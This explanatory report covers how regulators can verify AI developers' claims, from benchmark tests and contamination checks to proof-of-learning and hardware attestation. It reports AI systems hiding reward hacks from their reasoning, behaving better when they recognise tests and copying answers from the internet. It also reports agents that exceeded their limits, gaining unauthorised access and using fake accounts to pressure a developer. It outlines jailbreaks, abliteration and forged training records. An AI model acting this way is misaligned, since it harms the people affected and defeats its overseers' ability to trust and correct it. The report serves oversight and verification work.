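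Passing a regulator's test is only weak evidence that a model's developer did the required testing. Suppose 60% of developers do that testing, and 90% of their models pass the regulator's test, compared with 75% of models from developers who skipped the required testing. If a model passes, the probability that its developer did the testing rises only from 60% to 64%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 38%, which is a reason to ask for the developer's records but doesn't settle whether the testing was done.

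### Government tests of foreign models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service. Some tests measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. NIST (2025) reports that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

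A regulator could act on a gap that large, but couldn't tell from the figure whether DeepSeek never tested for jailbreaks or found the problem and released the model anyway. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The DeepSeek models might have learned these from Chinese websites or from deliberate post-training, and their answers alone don't show which.

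CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes such testing in more detail. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and the report is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks.

| What CAISI tested | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
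|---|---|---|
| Skill at building software attacks | ExploitBench, based on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 21.4%, against 57.2% for the best American model tested |
| Willingness to build them | 10 of those tasks, with up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Response to openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
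| Response to sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions | Answered more often than the American models |
| Resistance to hijacking | 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |

Some of these tests are small. A model that refused all 30 malicious requests might still comply with nearly one in ten requests of that kind.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking, but this does not prove that it skipped such tests, since it may have run them privately. CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had reported, which shows that Z.ai reported them accurately but not that it had them before it released the model.

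Closed models are harder to test without the developer's help. CAISI queried the American models through online services, and its capability tests used versions with some of the usual safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A regulator testing a closed foreign model would need the developer to agree to similar access.

Governments can also test models together. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tests included ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. These results help in deciding how urgently to worry about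 Kimi K3, but they don't show how Moonshot oversaw its training.

The British institute also tests American models, and one of its tests went badly wrong. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

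Those nine runs are firm evidence of how the model could behave, but they don't show that Anthropic had neglected its testing. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, a developer that tries the same challenge ten times still has about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Even 43 runs without misbehaviour would have shown only that it probably occurs in fewer than 7% of attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

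In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, even if nobody programmed it to. Its training data includes text about AI evaluations, and test scenarios often look artificial. In 2025 researchers asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92.

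If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then:

misbehaviour seen in tests = true rate of misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 2% of them. The researcher with the sniffer dog could correct for the dog's mistakes because she knew how often it made them, but nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, since it can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its own safety case.

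XenoSpectrum reports that in tests of Claude, Anthropic and the British institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had recognised that they were being tested. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because only the first supports a claim that the developer fixed the problem.

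Someone with access to a model's internals can investigate whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A regulator could try this on an open-weight model. With a closed model, the regulator can make its tests look more like ordinary use, for example by basing them on real customer requests, but it cannot easily check whether the model still recognises them as tests.

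### Benchmark questions in the training data

A developer may truthfully report that a model scored high on a test even though the test questions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, because people post benchmark questions and answers on websites that developers later scrape.

A regulator can look for contamination by comparing a public benchmark with a private one. CAISI has a private programming benchmark called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. Here are some of its results, in per cent, next to those for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems:

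| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |

GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 points behind on the private one. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could a weakness at rewriting tools, since the benchmarks measure different skills. CAISI had good reason to trust the private result more as a measure of ability, but the comparison is only suggestive evidence that Z.ai trained on the public questions.

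Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions of similar style and difficulty gives a better answer. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set in both respects. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models scored almost the same on both sets. Such a comparison needs many questions. If a model gets about 80% right on 1,000 old questions and 1,000 new ones, a difference of up to 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance. With 100 of each, the margin is 11 points.

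Another test has a false-positive rate that the tester can calculate. Benchmark files list their questions in a particular, often arbitrary, order. A model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the original order and to many shuffled versions, then counts how often a shuffled version is at least as probable, as in the canary lottery. Stanford researchers tried this in 2023 on a small model that they had deliberately trained on test sets. The method reliably detected test sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, but was unreliable for those that appeared once. It requires access to token probabilities, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

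Simpler checks, such as searching the training data for matching strings of words, can miss benchmark questions that have been reworded. In another 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded questions that such a search would not have found, and it scored about as well as GPT-4. So a positive result from a good contamination test is fairly strong evidence that the benchmark was in the training data, but a negative result doesn't rule it out.

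Some models look up the answers during the test. CAISI, a center within NIST, reviewed transcripts of models attempting 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to check for solutions copied from the internet. It found three cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with its o3. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the answer it contained. Testers can find such cheating by reading the transcripts, and a regulator could ask a developer for the transcripts behind its published scores.

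### Safeguards that someone else removed

A dangerous answer from a model doesn't prove that the developer neglected safety training, because users can undo that training later. In 2023 researchers removed much of the protection on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A method called abliteration needs no examples of harmful answers. The user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

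CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact and described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anybody can make a version without those refusals, so a regulator assessing the present danger should consider such versions too. When the regulator is judging what Z.ai did, however, only the official file is relevant. It should download the weights from Z.ai's own page or compare its copy's cryptographic fingerprint with the official file's, to avoid blaming Z.ai for a reseller's changes.

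The opposite mistake can happen with a closed service. If a developer adds a filter the week before an inspection, the regulator will find that the service refuses dangerous requests but cannot tell from the replies whether the filter was there when the service opened to the public.

### Was the written reasoning penalised?

A developer may claim that it never penalised the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but it could have done so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which introduced Google's safety measures for that model, disclosed that in one training run the company had accidentally applied its reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

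The details are in Google's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

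The model was probably taking more shortcuts by the end, but anyone who monitored only its reasoning would have seen openly discussed shortcuts fall sharply and might have concluded that it was becoming more honest. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

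In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although a single pair of small runs leaves some room for doubt.

An outsider with only the finished Gemini 4 Argon model could not have discovered the accident. It happened in a small run that was not part of any production model, so there was nothing in the released model to find.

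Suppose instead that Google had made the same mistake while training a model that it released. A regulator could set tasks that tempt the model to take shortcuts, find the solutions that took one, and measure how often the reasoning behind those solutions didn't mention it. The regulator would need the full text of the reasoning, which many commercial services replace with a summary. If it got the text, it would find a figure of around 36% but have nothing to compare it with. Some models leave things out because their developers trained them to be brief, or because they can take a simple shortcut without writing anything down.

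Earlier checkpoints would help a lot. About 32 shortcuts from each end of the run would usually be enough to tell 11.2% from 36.4%, according to the formula used above for matched documents, adapted to two percentages. The regulator would then know the model had become less open during training. To learn why, the regulator would have to see what the grader could read, or train a second model without the penalty.

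Outside testing can still raise suspicions. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with that ability may be better at keeping things out of its reasoning. But the ability has many possible causes, so it does not prove there was a penalty. The best evidence on this claim is the developer's grading code and a sample of what the grader received. Redwood Research recommended the same evidence after Anthropic's similar accident.

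### Traces of fine-tuning in activations

Unlike testing, penalties and safety training change the weights, so a regulator might look for evidence of them in the model's internals. When a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Comparing these activations before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

In 2025, researchers led by Julian Minder and Clément Dumas showed that a fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the subject of its fine-tuning, even when the model is reading unrelated text. They ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added a magnified version of that difference to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. A model trained on false baking advice,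 for example, would start writing about baking even though the prompt didn't mention food. An AI agent that used this method identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more often than agents that could only ask the model questions. The method worked on models with one billion to 32 billion weights.

These models had learned from narrow sets of documents on one theme. When the researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, the trace largely disappeared. Commercial post-training covers thousands of subjects, so its data is probably closer to the mixed data than to the narrow sets. The regulator also needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, though some developers of open-weight models publish both versions. In those cases the method could expose an undocumented round of narrow training, but it could hardly confirm that a developer had carried out a particular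 safety programme.

An exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 suggests that investigators can find much more when they have the training data. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The teams knew there was something to find, which made their job easier than a regulator's. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the exercise is stronger evidence for opening the developer's records than for reading the weights alone.

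### What reviewers inside the company found

Developers often learn late that their oversight has failed. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed several lapses. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they included exposing written reasoning to grading pressure, training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and, in one case, leaving agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. Screening can also miss a danger even when it works as described. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

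An outsider needs unusual access to judge a company's oversight of its AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they monitored AI internally. A regulator who has only a released model has none of this.

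METR's review of Anthropic's August report had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

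The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and no test of the finished Claude models would have corrected that. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a regulator would not normally let the company it is inspecting decide whether to publish the findings.

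A summary can also hide that a result is borderline. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but a regulator deciding whether the threshold applied would have needed the actual estimate.

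Even full access to a company's records can miss incidents if the company doesn't know where to look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. An auditor who relied on the first search would have missed the fourth incident even though the records were genuine.

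## Can a developer prove its training from records kept during the run?

A developer can give a regulator much better evidence than the finished model or an ordinary log if, during training, it keeps records that it cannot later alter without detection. The regulator or an outside auditor can then repeat parts of the training or check a mathematical proof that the training went as described. Repeating parts of the training works on small models but can miss small amounts of hidden data. Mathematical proofs could in principle cover every update, but they are still far too slow for a leading model.

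Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its data, code, starting weights and random seed. It makes this commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the data would produce a completely different fingerprint, so the developer can't swap the data later without detection. During training, the developer adds fingerprints of its checkpoints.

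### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a scheme of this kind for ownership disputes, in which a company has to show that it trained a model and that a rival stole it. It works like this:

1. The developer records the starting weights. If it says they were random, the verifier later runs a statistical test of whether they fit the stated distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
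2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k updates. It also records which examples went into each update, their fingerprints, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k updates and compares the result with the later one.

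The verifier accepts a stretch of training if:

distance between W′ and W ≤ δ

Here W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's own result and δ is the tolerance. Some tolerance is needed because different chips round numbers differently, even when the run is honest. δ should be larger than these rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two complete runs of the same recipe. The verifier checks the largest changes because honest training usually moves in small steps, while a forged record often contains a jump.

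The first step could help a regulator check a claim that a model was "trained from scratch". Without it, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more updates and say it had started from lucky random weights.

### Attacks on the record

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training the model, because it is hard to run gradient descent backwards from the final weights. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described a forgery that takes less work. The forger invents the checkpoints, then slightly alters the training examples until training on them seems to lead from one checkpoint to the next.

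Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included the original scheme's inventors, tested this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They could not get one version to work, and another worked only when the verifier chose loose settings, such as 100 updates between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked under many settings.

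Some forged records exploit the fixed tolerance, δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a stolen model's weights are at a distance of 50 from a random starting point. The forger places 1,000 checkpoints at intervals of 0.05 along a straight line between the two, and lists training settings that barely move the weights. A verifier who repeats any stretch of the training ends up almost where that stretch began, about 0.05 from the next checkpoint. That is within the tolerance, so the stretch passes even though the forger never trained the model.

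Other attacks exploit the verifier's decision to check only the largest updates. The forger includes a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to check and fakes the rest.

Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that depends on the size of the update:

δ = α × the smaller of ‖g‖ and ‖g′‖

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the recorded update and ‖g′‖ is the size of the verifier's. In the example, the verifier's update is close to zero, so the tolerance is too, and a gap of 0.05 fails. With α set to 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but nobody has proved that it would stop future ones. Fang and colleagues argue that such a proof would require solving open problems about how neural networks learn, including whether someone who knows the final weights can find a path to them that takes less computation but still looks like real training.

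*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the weakness in schemes based on retraining had still not been fixed. They also broke a newer scheme that uses only checkpoint statistics.

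In one proposed defense against forged training records, the verifier creates artificial data that would reproduce the recorded training path, trains new models on it, and tests them on real examples. Data recovered from a forged record should produce worse models. But the method compares records from rival claimants and picks the best, and a regulator usually has only one record from one developer.

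*PoLO* (2025) requires each training stage's checkpoint to contain a watermark derived from the previous stage. The verifier doesn't replay the training, so attacks that fool a replay don't apply. This may help establish who trained a model, but the verifier doesn't examine the training data, which many process rules cover.

### Proof-of-training-data

A regulator has to worry about a developer that did train the model, has every genuine checkpoint and plenty of computing power, and wants to lie about the data. In an ownership dispute, by contrast, the forger is a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for the regulator's case. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier tests it in three ways.

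**The seed.** The developer can't choose its random seed freely. It has to calculate it from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, and r is a short random number the developer picks, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer can't replace an incriminating batch in the log, because changing a single document would change the seed and reshuffle the documents, and the checkpoints would no longer match the order. The developer also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be.

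**Recent memories.** A checkpoint should fit the documents it has just learned from unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this with:

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Suppose the average loss on held-out documents is 3.0 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one training document falls from 3.0 to 2.9. Memorisation of that document has risen by 0.1. If the developer listed the documents in the wrong order, about half of those assigned to a given segment should show a rise above the median. The probability of 70 or more out of 100 doing so by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

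Choi and colleagues saw this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The test takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run. For each segment, the verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each about 1% of the documents, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as training (4 × 1% × ⅓).

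The verifier retrains any segment that looks suspicious, plus some chosen at random. Retraining 20 of 1,000 segments adds another 2% to the compute used for training.

The protocol caught these attacks in experiments on GPT-2:

| Attack | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of documents from before the join |
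| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints don't fit their supposed documents unusually well |
| Data subtraction | Claims to have used more data than it did | Too many of the claimed documents leave no trace |
| Data addition | Trains on extra data that it doesn't declare | An unusually large change in the weights, and a different result on retraining |

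Data addition is the most important attack on a "no opted-out works" claim, and the protocol handles it worst. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which undeclared documents to look for. Retraining can detect it only if the verifier picks a segment that contains the extra data. If a developer hid extra data in 200 of 1,000 segments, retraining 20 at random would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If the developer used only five segments, the chance would be about 10%.

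Small amounts of hidden data may also go undetected. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would have been 0.02% of a segment, and its effect might have fallen within the tolerance for hardware error. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors planted with small amounts of data. They add that a developer might make small direct changes to the weights, or disguise a large change by reporting a false learning rate.

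The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its own training text during the run and the developer can't hash that text in advance. So the protocol can't show whether a developer penalised a model's written reasoning. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. A foreign developer may refuse to share these, so Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

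### Narrowing a dispute by binary search

Under optimistic verification, everyone assumes the developer was honest until somebody challenges its claim. The challenger then repeats the whole training run and compares results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how the two sides can find the exact point where their runs diverge, so that a judge with little computing power can decide who is right.

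Each side hashes each of its checkpoints to produce a fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in a Merkle tree by hashing neighbouring pairs together, level by level, until one remains at the top. If the top fingerprints match, the runs match throughout. If they differ, the sides compare fingerprints one level down to find which half of the run differs first, then repeat the comparison within that half.

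Suppose a run has one million updates and both sides hash the weights after each one. Each round halves the number of updates in dispute, so twenty rounds are enough to leave one, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The judge then repeats that update from the last weights on which both sides agreed. If the developer refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed, it fails the audit.

A million 32-byte fingerprints take up 32 megabytes, and the whole tree takes up about 64 megabytes. A million full checkpoints of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model would take up 64,000 terabytes.

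Fingerprints must match exactly, because a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the fingerprint. Srivastava and colleagues do the arithmetic at higher precision and then round the results, which usually removes the differences between chips. Sometimes, though, the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the challenger rounds the same way.

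With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the challenger 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per update, which would be 20 terabytes over a million updates. Each update used only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the amount of data.

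A dishonest developer could choose how it rounds numbers during training to slightly influence which model results. Srivastava and colleagues think this influence is too small to plant a chosen backdoor, but they want more research on it.

The main problem for an importing country's regulator is that a challenger has to repeat the entire run. For a leading model, that means owning a cluster like the developer's. The developer also has to share its data. Liu and Sharma's system replays random updates instead, which takes far less computation. But if one of a million updates included an undeclared novel, a verifier who replayed 1,000 of them would have a 0.1% chance of choosing it.

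### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it correctly calculated each training update from the data and weights it had committed to, without revealing the data or weights. This could make it the most acceptable method for a foreign developer worried about trade secrets. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs normally reveal the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which calculation to check.

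Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer first writes the training calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. These sums are checked with a procedure called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the developer must give an answer consistent with it, and the remaining problem is half the size. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a developer that cheated would almost certainly be caught. For operations that don't reduce to sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct answers.

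The verifier can check a proof in between milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one is slow because the developer has to account for every intermediate number. Proving one fine-tuning update of a model with seven billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software works through the model one layer at a time.

Early systems, such as *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), handled networks with at most tens of millions of weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion by proving a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs of the same kind.

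| Source | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2024 system cited by Srivastava and colleagues | One update of all the weights, using 16 images | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One update of the add-on | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One update of the add-on | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |

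Nearly all of the 13 billion weights stayed fixed, so the proof covers much less training than that figure suggests. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning could help verify a company's claims about how it modified someone else's model, but it doesn't show how the original was trained.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finished checkpoint achieves a stated score on text chosen by an auditor, without using the training updates. The amount of computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the system covers took 131 seconds. A regulator could use this to check a closed model's performance without seeing its weights. But despite the name "proof of training", the proof is evidence for an outcome rule, because two developers could reach the same score with different data.

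### How far this is from a leading model

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that a developer's work in proving every update grows in proportion to the number of updates. Xia and colleagues put the work of proving a LoRA update at about 1,000 times that of the update itself. At that ratio, proving Olmo 3's 44-day main run, which was well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, would take the same cluster about 120 years. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times the work for large-scale training, which would mean 60,000 years for the same run.

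Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026) think a different design could reduce the added cost of training to 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. During training, the developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results, and the auditor would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. For each update the auditor then chose at random, the developer would repeat the calculation and prove the correctness of only a random sample of its numbers. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them with a probability of at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20.

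The design's proofs would also check the actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that the chips performed. Existing proofs convert the training calculation to whole numbers, so they verify a slightly different calculation.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which calculates gradients, for even a million weights. Earlier systems did this for larger networks using whole-number arithmetic, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to the arithmetic the chips actually perform. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek-V3. It also relies on random challenges, so it would probably miss the text of a novel hidden in a single update, as a replay would.

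### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer could prove every update, a regulator would know exactly which documents the model had learned from, but not whether the developer was allowed to use them. A scraped novel and a licensed copy have the same fingerprint. The developer could prove that every document came from an approved list, but someone would still have to check that the list was right. A fingerprint also doesn't show who wrote a text, so the committed data could include answers from another company's chatbot.

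A proof also covers only the run it describes. A developer could prove that it trained one model on licensed text, then offer customers a different one. If the weights are available to download, the regulator can hash the file and compare the result with the last fingerprint in the record. For an online service, the developer would have to prove that its replies came from the model in the record. Such proofs exist, but Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through 2,048 tokens took over 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

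Compute claims also depend on other runs. The Commission counts the compute a provider uses to generate private synthetic data, and that work may happen months earlier on machines that keep no records. Even a perfect proof of the main run would therefore establish only a minimum for total compute.

None of this helps much with a model that already exists. A fingerprint published today shows that the developer has the data now, not that it trained the model on that data two years ago. If the developer kept its old checkpoints and logs, a verifier could replay some updates, but the developer has had time to edit the logs. The developer could train again with full records, but that would normally produce a different model. The AI Act's later deadline for models already on the market doesn't help, because it is too late for their developers to commit to the data before training.

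## Can hardware certify a training run in another country?

Some chips can sign a statement about the code and data they have processed, which is called attestation. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and a regulator can check the signature without visiting the machine or knowing where it is. Developers can already certify small training runs this way, such as fine-tuning on one machine. Certifying the full training of a leading model is still impractical. A developer that keeps the machine in its own building may also be able to forge the signed statement.

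### From the chip to the certificate

Attestation relies on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody should be able to produce one without the private key.

When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software, from the firmware up to the operating system. These hashes are called measurements, and they change if somebody alters the software. The training then runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the machine whose contents even the operator should be unable to read or change. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurements and hashes of the training run's inputs and outputs.

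Aguirre and Millet describe an early prototype called AICert, which certifies fine-tuning. It relies on a security chip that most servers already contain. In 2024 it ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and needed publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, present a more capable prototype that uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose a developer in Texas wants to fine-tune a model on 10,000 licensed novels and offer it in France:

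1. The machine hashes the novels, the starting model and the training code as it reads them.
2. The Nvidia chip signs a statement about its own configuration, including whether it is in its protected mode.
3. When training ends, the machine hashes the new weights.
4. The Intel processor signs a report that covers all these hashes and the Nvidia statement.
5. The French regulator checks the signatures with help from Intel and Nvidia. It then hashes the weights on sale and compares the result with the hash in the report.

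Large datasets don't fit in the protected memory, and training software usually picks documents in random order. The prototype therefore hashes each document as the software reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores their order, much like addition. If three documents had hashes of 17, 42 and 8, the total would be 67 in any order, and replacing a document would change it. Real hashes are so long that finding another set with the same total is infeasible. The whole process added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

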